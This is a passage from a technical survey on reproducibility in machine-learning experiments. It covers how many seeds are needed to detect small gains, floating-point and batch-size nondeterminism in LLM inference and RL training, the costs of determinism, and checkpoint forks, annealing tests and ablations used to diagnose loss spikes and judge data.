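1. The average of n runs has variance σ²/n. The difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²/n, so its standard error is σ√(2/n).
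2. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%, the researcher announces a difference only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.
3. The researcher also wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power. In a bell curve, 80% of results lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. The true difference must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.
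4. Setting δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives the number of runs per recipe:

**n = 2 × 2.80² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/δ²**

If σ = 0.002 and δ = 0.001 bits per byte, then σ²/δ² is 4 and the researcher needs 63 runs of each recipe. At five minutes per run on one GPU, the 126 runs take 10.5 hours. This σ is realistic. The standard deviation of 0.0082 in *Pre-training under infinite compute* comes to about 0.003 bits per byte, if the loss is in nats per token and a token averages four bytes.

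Because δ is squared, an improvement half as large takes four times as many runs to confirm. Small gains in noisy tests are therefore expensive to confirm. Karpathy ran the same nanochat command seven times and got CORE scores that spanned 0.017, which suggests a σ of about 0.006. The change in his batch-size experiment took one command to make, but confirming its gain of 0.002 would take around 155 runs of each recipe. At $73 a run, the two sets of runs would cost more than $22,000.

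Running each recipe once is a poor substitute for repeated runs. In simulations based on their five tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues found that single-run comparisons detected a nonexistent improvement about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the improvements worth finding. They prefer to count one recipe as better only if it beats the other in at least 75% of runs. They calculate that this test takes 29 runs of each recipe.

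These calculations are easy to automate. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026), for example, the software accepts an agent's result only after comparing it with measured seed noise. But running more seeds cannot remove every kind of luck. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows that different programs for the same idea also score differently.

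### Pairing the seeds

Researchers can often use fewer runs if they train both recipes with the same seeds. Suppose seed 5 puts the training text in an unhelpful order, which would raise either recipe's loss by 0.003. If only one recipe uses seed 5, the extra 0.003 looks like a difference between the recipes. If both use it, the 0.003 cancels out when the researcher subtracts one loss from the other.

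Let A and B be the losses of the two recipes with the same seed, and let ρ be the correlation between them across seeds. It is 1 if good and bad seeds affect both recipes identically, and 0 if a seed's effect on one recipe gives no information about its effect on the other. The variance of the difference is

**Var(A − B) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)**

The number of pairs is therefore 15.7 (1 − ρ) σ²/δ². If ρ is 0.9 in the example above, about 7 pairs are enough, and the 14 runs take 70 minutes. The formula treats the noise as known, so a researcher who has to estimate it from the same few pairs needs about 9. The table shows the number of runs of each recipe for σ = 0.002 and the total time for both recipes on one GPU.

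| True difference (bits per byte) | Separate seeds | Paired, ρ = 0.5 | Paired, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 63 (10.5 hours) | 32 (5.3 hours) | 7 (1.2 hours) |
| 0.0005 | 252 (42 hours) | 126 (21 hours) | 26 (4.3 hours) |
| 0.00025 | 1,005 (168 hours) | 503 (84 hours) | 101 (17 hours) |

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tried this in a simulated economy where a learning program sets taxes, with and without a universal basic income. Across 22 seeds, the correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income lowered a standard measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. With pairing, the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027. When Sharma analysed the same 44 runs as if they were unpaired, the interval ran from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

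Pairing works this well only if both recipes respond similarly to the same seed. Sharma suggests that in the simulator each seed leads to one of a few tax systems, and that adding a basic income changes that system only slightly. Language models may not behave like this. If a new recipe changes the architecture, the same seed no longer gives matching starting weights, and the two recipes may share only the data order. Even a small change to the program can shift the sequence of random numbers, so the two runs make different random choices.

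The evidence on language models is thin and mixed. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, runs with the same data order varied almost as much as runs that shared neither data order nor starting weights. Comparing the variances gives a correlation of only about 0.14 for runs that share the data order and 0.23 for runs that share the starting weights. At 0.14, pairing would cut the 63 runs only to 54. The three seeds in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* imply a much higher correlation, around 0.9, between the average test scores of the two recipes, if the paper lists the seeds in the same order both times. Neither study has enough runs to settle the matter, so researchers need to measure ρ for the change they are testing. They risk little by trying pairing, since it does about as well as separate seeds when there is no correlation and worse only when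 the correlation is negative.

### Why biological noise is harder to reduce

Biologists also repeat their experiments and average the results, and the same formula for n applies. They can make their comparisons fairer by using inbred animals or by dividing one cell culture between two treatments. But they cannot start two cultures in exactly the same state and expose them to the same sequence of chance events. They also cannot hold every source of variation fixed except one, as Bouthillier and colleagues did 200 times for each source, and often they do not know what all the sources are. A machine learning researcher can list most of the sources from the code, measure how much each contributes, and run more seeds until the remaining noise is small enough to answer the question.

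This advantage depends on the size of the model. For five-minute runs, 63 repetitions take less than a day on one GPU. *PolyPythias* stopped at 410 million weights because its budget could not cover both larger models and many seeds. *Variance-Adaptive Muon*, which tests models of up to 1.2 billion weights, describes repeating all its comparisons with several seeds as computationally impractical. At these sizes, researchers can still calculate how many runs they need, but they often cannot afford them.

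## Numerical studies: why the same code and seed can give different results

Seed noise comes from choices that a researcher deliberately leaves to chance, but results can also vary when the code, data, settings and seed are all the same. For example, Karpathy launched one nanochat command seven times and got clearly different CORE scores. This same-seed noise is harder to understand, because a program given identical inputs should do exactly the same thing every time. Much of it starts with how computers round numbers when they add them.

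### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, a kind of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. In ordinary arithmetic, the order of addition makes no difference. In floating-point arithmetic it can:

- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros. A standard Python number holds about 16 significant digits, too few to record an extra 0.1 on a number that large, so the 0.1 disappears in the first line. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. The example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. In the same study, adding one set of eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gives 102 different totals.

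Language models are especially prone to this because they often use BF16, a short number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next BF16 number after 1 is about 1.008. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, just enough to round the total up to 1.008. Starting from 1 and adding them one at a time leaves the total at 1. In FP32, a format twice as long, both orders give the same result.

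A rounding difference turns into a different answer in five steps:

1. To compute one number inside the model, the program adds up thousands of products.
2. A GPU speeds this up by splitting the sum into parts, adding each part on a separate core and then combining the partial sums.
3. The fastest way to split a sum depends on the amount of work, the number of GPUs and the type of chip, so the software splits the same sum differently in different circumstances.
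4. Each way of splitting rounds at different points, and the last digits of the result change.
5. This usually does no harm. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, the change can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different word.

### Batch size and timing

Thinking Machines Lab rejected timing, a common explanation for varying answers, in the case of models that are only answering questions. If each core adds its part to a running total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which core is fastest. Programs that run a trained model rarely add numbers this way. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same result every time, down to the last bit.

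The lab traced the variation to batch size instead. A server processes requests from many users together in batches. Its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, split sums differently for small and large batches. The server would give the same answers if it received the same set of requests again, but each user controls only their own request, and other users' requests can change the batch size and so change the answer.

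To see how often this happens, the lab sent one request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. The temperature was 0, so the program always took the most probable token instead of choosing at random. The model still produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

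The fix is to make the kernels batch-invariant, which means they add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. For example, software might normally divide a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 when four cores are free, and into fewer parts when the GPU is busy. A batch-invariant kernel always uses parts of 256, which here leaves a last part of 232. With such kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. On a smaller test, the normal software took 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version 55 and an improved one 42.

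Timing does matter in training. After the model makes its predictions, the training program works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *DASH* that the standard fast method for one part of this calculation, the backward pass of attention, lets cores add their results in whatever order they finish. Two runs on the same machine can therefore differ even when their batches are identical.

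### The effect on test scores

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these differences change benchmark results. They ran four models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, on 12 set-ups, one for each combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes. The program always took the most probable token. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 problems and MATH500 has 500.

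| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The first two models reason at length before they answer, which gives a small difference more chances to change a token. In one case, one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% as the next word, while another gave them 46.64% and 46.65%, which changed the choice. More than 90% of the first model's MATH500 answers diverged somewhere between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

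The standard deviation of 9.15 points is about what one would get for the percentage of heads in 30 coin tosses, and 12 set-ups give only a rough estimate of it. It also applies to researchers who rely on a single run. Averaging, the usual remedy for seed noise, reduces this variation too. When the team sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem and averaged the scores, the standard deviation between set-ups was below 0.9 points for every model, and FP32 was no longer clearly better for the two reasoning models.

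A model's output can also change without changing a study's conclusions. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), the same software ran one small model on two types of GPU, and the tokens differed in about 58% of calls. Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point, and all nine rechecked conclusions stayed the same. In *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), changing only the load on a server altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. That share is small, but it could decide a comparison between two models whose scores are one point apart.

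### How a small difference grows during training

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier twice with every source of randomness fixed. In the second run, they changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could store. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training images, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. The gap then narrowed, and the models finished at 90.0% and 90.12%, but with very different weights.

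The difference grows because slightly different weights lead to slightly different corrections at the next step, which move the weights further apart. The researchers then trained 100 models for each source of variation:

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 |
| Order of the images | 0.25 |
| Only the low-level GPU library's order of operations | 0.22 |
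| Everything | 0.26 |

In this experiment, runs with the same seed varied about as much as runs with different seeds, and the same was true for a small language model. This supports the earlier explanation for why the effects of separate noise sources do not simply add together. In modern language models, same-seed runs may vary less than runs with different seeds. The same-seed differences in *Variance-Adaptive Muon* are well below the variation between seeds in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, though the two studies used different models.

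The timing of the disturbance also matters. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a partly trained network, changed one slightly and trained both in exactly the same way. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions. The researchers could tell because a blend of the two networks did worse than either. The same change had no such effect later in training. Summers and Dinneen found that sensitivity declined more slowly. The final spread was nearly as large when they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 passes as when it was there from the start. But their randomness continued until the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change. Kwok and colleagues also found that pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable. Fine-tuning an existing model should therefore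 be less sensitive to rounding than training a new one, although the stability of pre-trained networks varied a good deal between tasks.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Reinforcement learning on language models is more vulnerable to these numerical differences because it uses two programs that should compute the same probabilities. The sampler generates answers quickly, one token at a time. The trainer then processes whole answers, recomputes each token's probability and adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Both programs use the same weights, but they split their sums differently, so they get different probabilities for the same tokens.

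For each token, let δ be the log of the trainer's probability minus the log of the sampler's. Many training methods multiply each token's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its probability at sampling time, which measures how much the model has changed since it wrote the answer. Before the first update this ratio should be exactly 1, but it is e^δ. Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, found that δ was typically 65–96% as large as the change from a whole training step, so the error in the ratio is nearly as large as the change it is meant to measure.

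These errors add up over a long answer because the sampler is more likely to pick tokens whose probability it has overestimated. On the tokens it picks, the trainer's probability is therefore lower on average. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, the average gap in log probability was about 0.001 per token, which adds up to 4 over an answer of 4,000 tokens. The trainer would typically assign the whole answer only about 2% (e^−4) of the probability that the sampler did.

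When Zhu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights in the ordinary way, its accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at 34.3% and then fell to 2.2% by step 300. When they used the same recipe but made the numbers in the two programs identical, the model kept improving. Making the numbers nearly identical would probably not have helped much, because changing one number for one token by a single rounding unit brought back 69–91% of the usual mismatch on the tokens after it.

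It is less clear whether a statistical correction is enough. Reweighting the tokens to correct for the mismatch kept training stable in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, but delayed the collapse by only 20 steps in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Combining several corrections prevented the collapse but made each step take 35–47% longer. Zhu and colleagues ran each version only once, and reinforcement learning is noisy. However, Xin and colleagues also saw an ordinary run collapse and a matched one stay stable, so the mismatch is very likely a real cause of collapse.

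This can mislead a research agent. If it tests a new reward and training collapses, the reward may be bad, or the numerical differences between the sampler and trainer may have grown. The agent couldn't tell which by inspecting its own change to the code.

### What determinism costs and who pays for it

The two most widely used programs for serving open models, vLLM and SGLang, now have deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang built on Thinking Machines Lab's kernels. These modes can slow down serving. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which one request that needed a repeatable answer slowed down the ten others in its batch too.

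Newer methods add much less overhead. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch shape fixed without changing the kernels. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels but use fixed rules to choose among them. Zhu and colleagues convert some numbers to integers before adding them, because integer addition gives the same total in any order.

In the most ambitious project, *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model so that anyone can recompute any step on different hardware and get exactly the same bits. An ordinary deterministic mode guarantees this only on the same type of machine. Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. The random numbers generated from one seed also differ between manufacturers. The team had to resolve each of these differences by hand.

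| Study | What becomes repeatable | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Answers from one GPU | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| Gond and colleagues | One request in a batch of 11, with SGLang's mode | 56% fewer tokens per second for the batch |
| Qiang and colleagues | The backward pass of attention in training | Up to 37.9% lower speed for that part, before their improvements |
| Xin and colleagues | Answers from several GPUs | 1.67–10.3 times the delay per token with built-in modes, 1.04–1.17 times with theirs |
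| *BlockLock* | Answers, with a fixed batch shape | 5.4–6.9% more delay |
| Zhu and colleagues | Agreement between sampler and trainer | 0.98–1.04 times the normal step time |
| Donaghy and colleagues | A whole training run, on many types of hardware | About 5 times the normal cost |

The last figure is on the low side because Donaghy and colleagues did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit integers to save time. The model's loss ended up about 0.2 nats higher than an ordinary version's, a large gap compared with seed noise. With BF16, the repeatable version was 12 times slower than ordinary software on one machine.

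Large developers already use the kind of determinism that takes less computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese company's model, describes batch-invariant and deterministic kernels for training and for answering requests, with "minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek uses them to find bugs and investigate sudden jumps in the loss. ByteDance uses Zhou, Zhao and colleagues' *OpGuard*, a tool that compares two training runs bit by bit and reports the first difference. The company has diagnosed more than twenty production problems with it and cut debugging from days to minutes. According to Zhu and colleagues, however, most companies still accept the mismatch in their reinforcement learning systems and correct for it.

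So a machine learning researcher who controls the hardware can repeat an experiment exactly, often with a few per cent more computing time, whereas a chemist cannot. For most comparisons, running a few more seeds is a better use of computing time, because an exact rerun repeats the same random choices. Determinism is more useful for finding faults and for experiments that continue one run in two different ways.

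### What an outside researcher cannot control

Some of the conditions that affect an experiment's result are not recorded in its code or seed. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, rerunning a reinforcement learning experiment exactly requires uninstalling one library, switching on deterministic modes in two programs and setting three further variables on the machine. A different version of a library can also change the results. An outsider can copy these settings if the original team recorded them, but may not have access to the same chips.

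Hardware can also make mistakes without reporting them, which is called silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compares training on faulty machines from a data centre with training on healthy ones. Some faults did not show up in the loss, while the worst ruined the model. Such machines are rare because manufacturers and data centres test for them. The study probably exaggerates their effect, because it does all of a model's training on a faulty machine, whereas a large training run would have one bad machine among thousands.

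Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, simulated occasional faults in models of up to 1.3 billion weights and limited the damage by watching for suspicious updates and recomputing the latest step. Determinism makes this kind of check much stronger, because any difference between two computations of the same step, even in one bit, then points to a fault, whereas normally it could just be rounding. But only the people who run the machines can make the check.

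Outsiders have the least control over hosted models, because the company that runs them on its servers chooses the hardware, software and batch size. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that the same open model performs differently across providers, and found that OpenAI's service occasionally gave different tokens even with a fixed seed. The company can also replace the model. Donaghy and colleagues point out that AI companies can downgrade what paying subscribers get. A user who gets a different answer a month later cannot tell from that answer whether the model, the software or only the traffic has changed.

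This affects automated research because many research agents run on hosted models. The training runs an agent launches may be repeatable to the last bit, even though its decisions are not. Researchers can save everything the agent wrote and rerun its experiments from that record. But if the company withdraws the model, nobody outside it can test whether the agent would make the same choices again.

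## Interventions on training: forks, exact reruns and ablations

A training run is a program, so a researcher can stop it, copy it and continue the copies in different ways. For example, a researcher might want to know, at step 90,000 of a 100,000-step run, whether more mathematics in the training text would help. The researcher loads the latest checkpoint twice, adds mathematics to the training text for one copy and leaves the other unchanged as a control. Both copies have the same training up to step 90,000, so that training can't explain a difference between them. Few other sciences have such closely matched controls. A-Lab, for instance, could not have copied a half-reacted powder in the furnace and cooled the copies at different speeds.

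### What a checkpoint has to contain

The weights alone are not enough to continue a run as if nothing had happened.

| What to save | What it does | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | They are the model | There is nothing to continue |
| Optimizer state | Keeps running averages that set the size of each weight change | The first updates can be badly sized, and the loss may jump |
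| Position in the data | Determines which batches come next | The run repeats or skips text, and two forks may train on different text by accident |
| Random-number state | Determines later random choices, such as dropout | The forks make different random choices, which adds seed noise to the comparison |

The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients (the calculated directions in which to adjust the weights) and one of their squares. *COPUS* (2026), a study of batch sizes, shows that the loss spikes if researchers enlarge the batch partway through a run and raise the learning rate to match. The average of the squares still reflects the old batches, so the updates are too large for the few steps it takes the average to catch up.

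Researchers sometimes discard the optimizer state on purpose. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports on six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team started the second phase of training its largest model, which has 375 billion weights, with only the weights from the first phase. To avoid a sudden disruption, it lowered the learning rate to a ten-thousandth of its peak and raised it again over 1,000 steps. The loss still rose from an average of 0.88 at the end of the first phase to 1.10 over the next 100 steps, but the team had also changed the training data, so the increase does not measure the effect of discarding the optimizer state.

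Even from a complete checkpoint, two identical continuations can produce different results because of rounding. A careful researcher therefore runs at least one extra unchanged continuation, and trusts an effect only if it is clearly larger than the difference between the unchanged runs.

### What forking saves

Forking is also cheap. If a researcher wants n variants of the last fraction f of a run, the shared part needs training only once:

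**cost in full runs = (1 − f) + n × f**

Training ten variants of the last tenth of a run takes as much compute as 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.9 full runs, instead of 10, because the variants share the first nine tenths. Ten variants of the last half take 5.5. If the developer was going to train the model anyway, the shared part requires no extra compute.

A fork can realistically cover just the last tenth of a training run. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on about 1.9 trillion carefully chosen tokens, 11% of the total. Running the first stage once and the final stage ten times would have taken about as many tokens as two full runs.

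The learning-rate schedule affects how easy it is to fork a run. Many recipes lower the learning rate gradually over the whole run, so every checkpoint depends on when the run was planned to end. Others hold the rate constant and lower it only at the end, a step known as annealing. Researchers can then start annealing from any checkpoint in the constant phase. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) evaluated several candidate checkpoints and found that the latest was not the best one to start from. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes three such branches for a Japanese model, which ended after about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, and reports that scores improved rapidly in each. A checkpoint from the constant phase therefore understates how well the model would score after annealing, so a fair comparison has to anneal both models.

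### When a run's outcome is settled

A fork can show how much of a run's outcome is still open at a given moment. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, did this with image classifiers:

1. They trained a network for k steps and made two copies.
2. They finished training the copies on the same images, but with different random orders and different random alterations to the images.
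3. They blended the two finished networks at 30 points along a straight line between their weights. Halfway along, for example, each weight is the average of its two final values.
4. They took the highest error along the line and subtracted the average error of the two finished networks. They called the result the error barrier and counted anything below 2 percentage points as no barrier.

If the copies misclassify 8% and 10% of test images and the worst blend misclassifies 30%, the barrier is 21 points, the difference between 30% and the copies' average of 9%. A high barrier means the copies have found solutions that can't be blended without a large rise in error. If there is no barrier, the copies are in the same low-error region.

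For all but the smallest network, blending the weights of copies that separated at the very start of training produced a network no better than random guessing. When the copies separated a little later, the blend no longer had a higher error than the copies themselves.

| Network | Images | No barrier if copied after |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | The start |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, small photographs | 1.5% of training |
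| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10, small photographs | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet, larger photographs | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, larger photographs | 20% |

Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. To check, the researchers trained the CIFAR-10 copies for a full-length run after the split, whatever the value of k, and found the same barriers.

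So the general region where these runs ended was settled early, but Summers and Dinneen's results suggest that the final score was not. A late fork keeps both copies in the same region, which makes them easier to compare but does not remove the noise. It is also a poor way to test choices whose main effect comes early. Frankle and colleagues studied only image classifiers, so the percentages may be quite different for language models.

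### Loss spikes: bad data or a bad combination

Reruns from a checkpoint can also help find the cause of a fault. While Google was training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, the loss spiked about 20 times. According to *COPUS*, the team handled each spike by restarting from a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipping the batch that had triggered it.

To test whether bad text in those batches had caused the spikes, the PaLM team replayed the same batches from different checkpoints. The spikes did not come back, according to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026), so the data alone were not enough to cause one. The state of the model alone was not enough either, since training from the earlier checkpoint went smoothly without those batches. The spikes probably came from the combination of a particular batch and a particular model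 state.

Chen and colleagues studied such combinations in small models, using high learning rates to provoke spikes. At the peak of one spike, the model was given a sentence ending in "The Command", which should have continued with "ery", for "Commandery". It gave nearly all the probability to "ible" instead, and its loss on "ery" was 610 nats. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7 nats. Skipping the batches that set off spikes only postponed the next spike. Changing the architecture so that the model could adjust the scale of its normalization layers worked better, and the spikes largely disappeared in all five paired-seed comparisons. The batches seem to have triggered an instability already in the model. PaLM's spikes may have had another cause, because PaLM was hundreds of times larger and its developers were not trying to make training unstable.

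*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling models, also attributes loss spikes to specific interactions between data and optimizer state. When the loss spikes, the Ling developers skip the update and reuse the same text in later batches, which would make little sense if the text itself were harmful.

The largest K2-Horizon model has a more detailed record of reruns. Near step 199,555 its loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Six of the next ten attempts reached step 199,538, and in five of those six the loss spiked again within a few steps. The team then went back to step 196,000, and that replay passed the same point without a spike, as did four later restarts from step 199,500. If every run used the same batches, as replays normally do, the text cannot have been the whole cause. Small numerical differences probably grew over the extra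 3,500 steps, so the model reached that point in a slightly different state.

More spikes followed, and software resumed the run from step 200,500 more than forty times before a restart from an earlier checkpoint got training past that stretch. The team made 40 of these deeper rollbacks in total during pre-training. In the first phase, 69% of spikes occurred on branches the team later discarded. Someone who ran the published recipe from the beginning would probably not follow the same path, because it also depended on decisions engineers made along the way.

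The open project Marin used forks to choose between explanations. At step 80,000, spikes in its model with 32 billion weights had become unavoidable. In its retrospective on that model, Marin describes three continuations from the same checkpoint:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt part of the optimizer state | Stable for a few thousand steps, then more spikes |
| Switched to a different optimizer, Muon | Spikes came slightly later, and training eventually failed |
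| Added QK-Norm, which keeps numbers inside the attention layers from growing too large | The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared |

The developers concluded that the cause lay in the attention layers. This is probably right, since the third continuation ran for another 80,000 steps without trouble. That continuation added QK-Norm but also raised the learning rate gradually, though a 1,000-step warm-up is unlikely to explain such a lasting effect. The case against Muon is weaker, because the developers had not tuned its settings.

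### Judging new data late in training

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a test of whether a new dataset is worth adding to the training data. Meta's researchers took a half-trained model with 8 billion weights and annealed it on 40 billion tokens, with 30% from the new dataset and 70% from the usual mixture. This was more efficient than running experiments at different scales for every small dataset.

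An alternative that seems to need less computing is to train a small model from scratch on each dataset. *Zyda-2* (2024), which describes a collection of training text, compared the two approaches and got a much clearer signal from annealing for a similar amount of computing. A model that has already trained for a long time can show progress on knowledge tests that a small new model can barely answer.

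The OLMo researchers run shorter annealing runs, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) calls microanneals. To test a mathematics source, they mix it with roughly the same amount of general text. For *Olmo 3* (2025), each microanneal used 5 to 10 billion tokens. Sources that did well then went into a 100-billion-token test of the whole mixture, which showed how they worked together. The length of a test may also affect the result, so *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) measures the value of data with annealing runs of six lengths, from 2.1 to 75 billion tokens.

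Annealing raises scores by itself, so researchers need to separate its effect from that of the data. The *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes three continuations from the same checkpoint. The first lowered the learning rate on the old data, the second also used better-filtered data, and the third added more multilingual text, mathematics and code as well. That last addition raised the score on a knowledge test from 61% to 63.25% in English and from 46.75% to 50% in Japanese.

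A recent example is *KletterMix* (2026), which tests a collection of German text by annealing existing models on it. The first model had 0.6 billion weights, had trained on another German collection, and averaged about 38.3 on four tests. Annealing it on KletterMix raised the average to 39.4, while annealing it on a rival collection, GermanWeb, lowered it to 37.6. Differences this small could partly be noise. The effect was larger in a fork of a public OLMo 3 checkpoint with 7 billion weights, which was annealed on about 12 billion tokens. Replacing a fifth of that text with KletterMix raised the German average by 4.5 points.

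### Training ablations and interactions

In a training ablation, a researcher removes part of the recipe, such as a data source or an extra term in the loss, and trains the model again. An activation ablation, which disables part of a finished model, measures something different because the rest of the model has already adapted to that part. Researchers usually start with the full recipe and leave out one component at a time. Marin did this in 2026, and Chen and colleagues report that its models became substantially worse without z-loss, a penalty that keeps a model's raw output scores from growing too large.

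Removing components one at a time can be misleading if they interact. Suppose a recipe has two components, A and B. The table gives invented validation losses for two situations.

| Components in the recipe | A and B do the same job | A and B only work together |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| A only | 0.760 | 0.800 |
| B only | 0.760 | 0.800 |
| Both | 0.755 | 0.760 |

If components A and B do the same job, removing either one raises the loss by only 0.005. A researcher might decide that both are nearly useless and drop them, expecting the loss to rise by 0.010, but it rises by 0.045. If A and B only work together, removing either one raises the loss by 0.040, so the two seem to reduce it by 0.080 in total, twice the real gain. A researcher who started with the bare recipe and added one component at a time would see no effect and give up on both.

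All four versions are necessary to measure the interaction:

**interaction = loss with both − loss with A only − loss with B only + loss with neither**

The result is zero if the effects are additive. Here it is 0.035 when the components do the same job and −0.040 when they work only in combination.

The number of runs grows quickly. Leaving out each of ten components in turn takes 11 runs, but testing every combination takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Noise increases the number further, because an interaction estimate combines four noisy averages instead of two. Its variance is 4σ²/n, so detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs in total as detecting a simple difference of the same size. With σ = 0.002 and an interaction of 0.001 bits per byte, that means 504 runs, or 42 hours of five-minute runs on one GPU. An agent can schedule these runs and repeat its ablations whenever the recipe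 changes, but the approach is infeasible for large models.

Such interactions do occur. While preparing a model with 8 billion weights, Marin tested sources such as scientific papers and Wikipedia in short annealing runs. With 30% of this high-quality text, the model predicted similar text better than a control trained only on the usual mixture, but did worse on tests of ability. The developers suspected that these sources contain few multiple-choice questions and similar exercises, so they tried FLAN, a dataset of such tasks. With 30% FLAN and no high-quality text, the model also did worse than the control. The best result came from 15% of each, although testing the two sources separately would have ruled both out.

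In large runs, developers often change several things at once and never find out which one helped. Marin's developers annealed their larger model twice from the same checkpoint. The second time, they used a better method of shuffling the text, replaced some of the mathematics data and later added Python code. The model's score rose from 29.3 to 42.7 on a programming test and from 54.7 to 69.1 on a set of school mathematics problems. The Python code is a plausible reason for the programming gain. In the first attempt, the developers had also accidentally trained the model on answers to the mathematics test, in a format that made it do worse on the standard version. But two runs are not enough to isolate the effect of the shuffling, and each took more than a trillion tokens.

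*No Second Run* (2026) describes the training of a model with 30 billion weights. The average score after a trillion tokens rose from 47.8 in the first pilot run to 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run, but the data and the recipe changed together. An ablation that isolates a single cause takes weeks of GPU time, so the team never tested most of its hypotheses in a full run. The team mainly used agents to search logs and code for the causes of faults, and to improve parts of the system that it could rerun with little compute.

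### From one checkpoint to other runs

A fork shows what a change does to one model at one point in training. Marin's result with FLAN did not hold when the developers later added FLAN, along with synthetic mathematics, to the 8-billion-weight model after annealing. The model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, went from 65.3% to 65.1%. A dataset that does little for a model already trained on trillions of tokens might still be useful if included from the beginning. The end of training is also not necessarily the best place for good data. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) calls the rule of putting it there a flawed heuristic.

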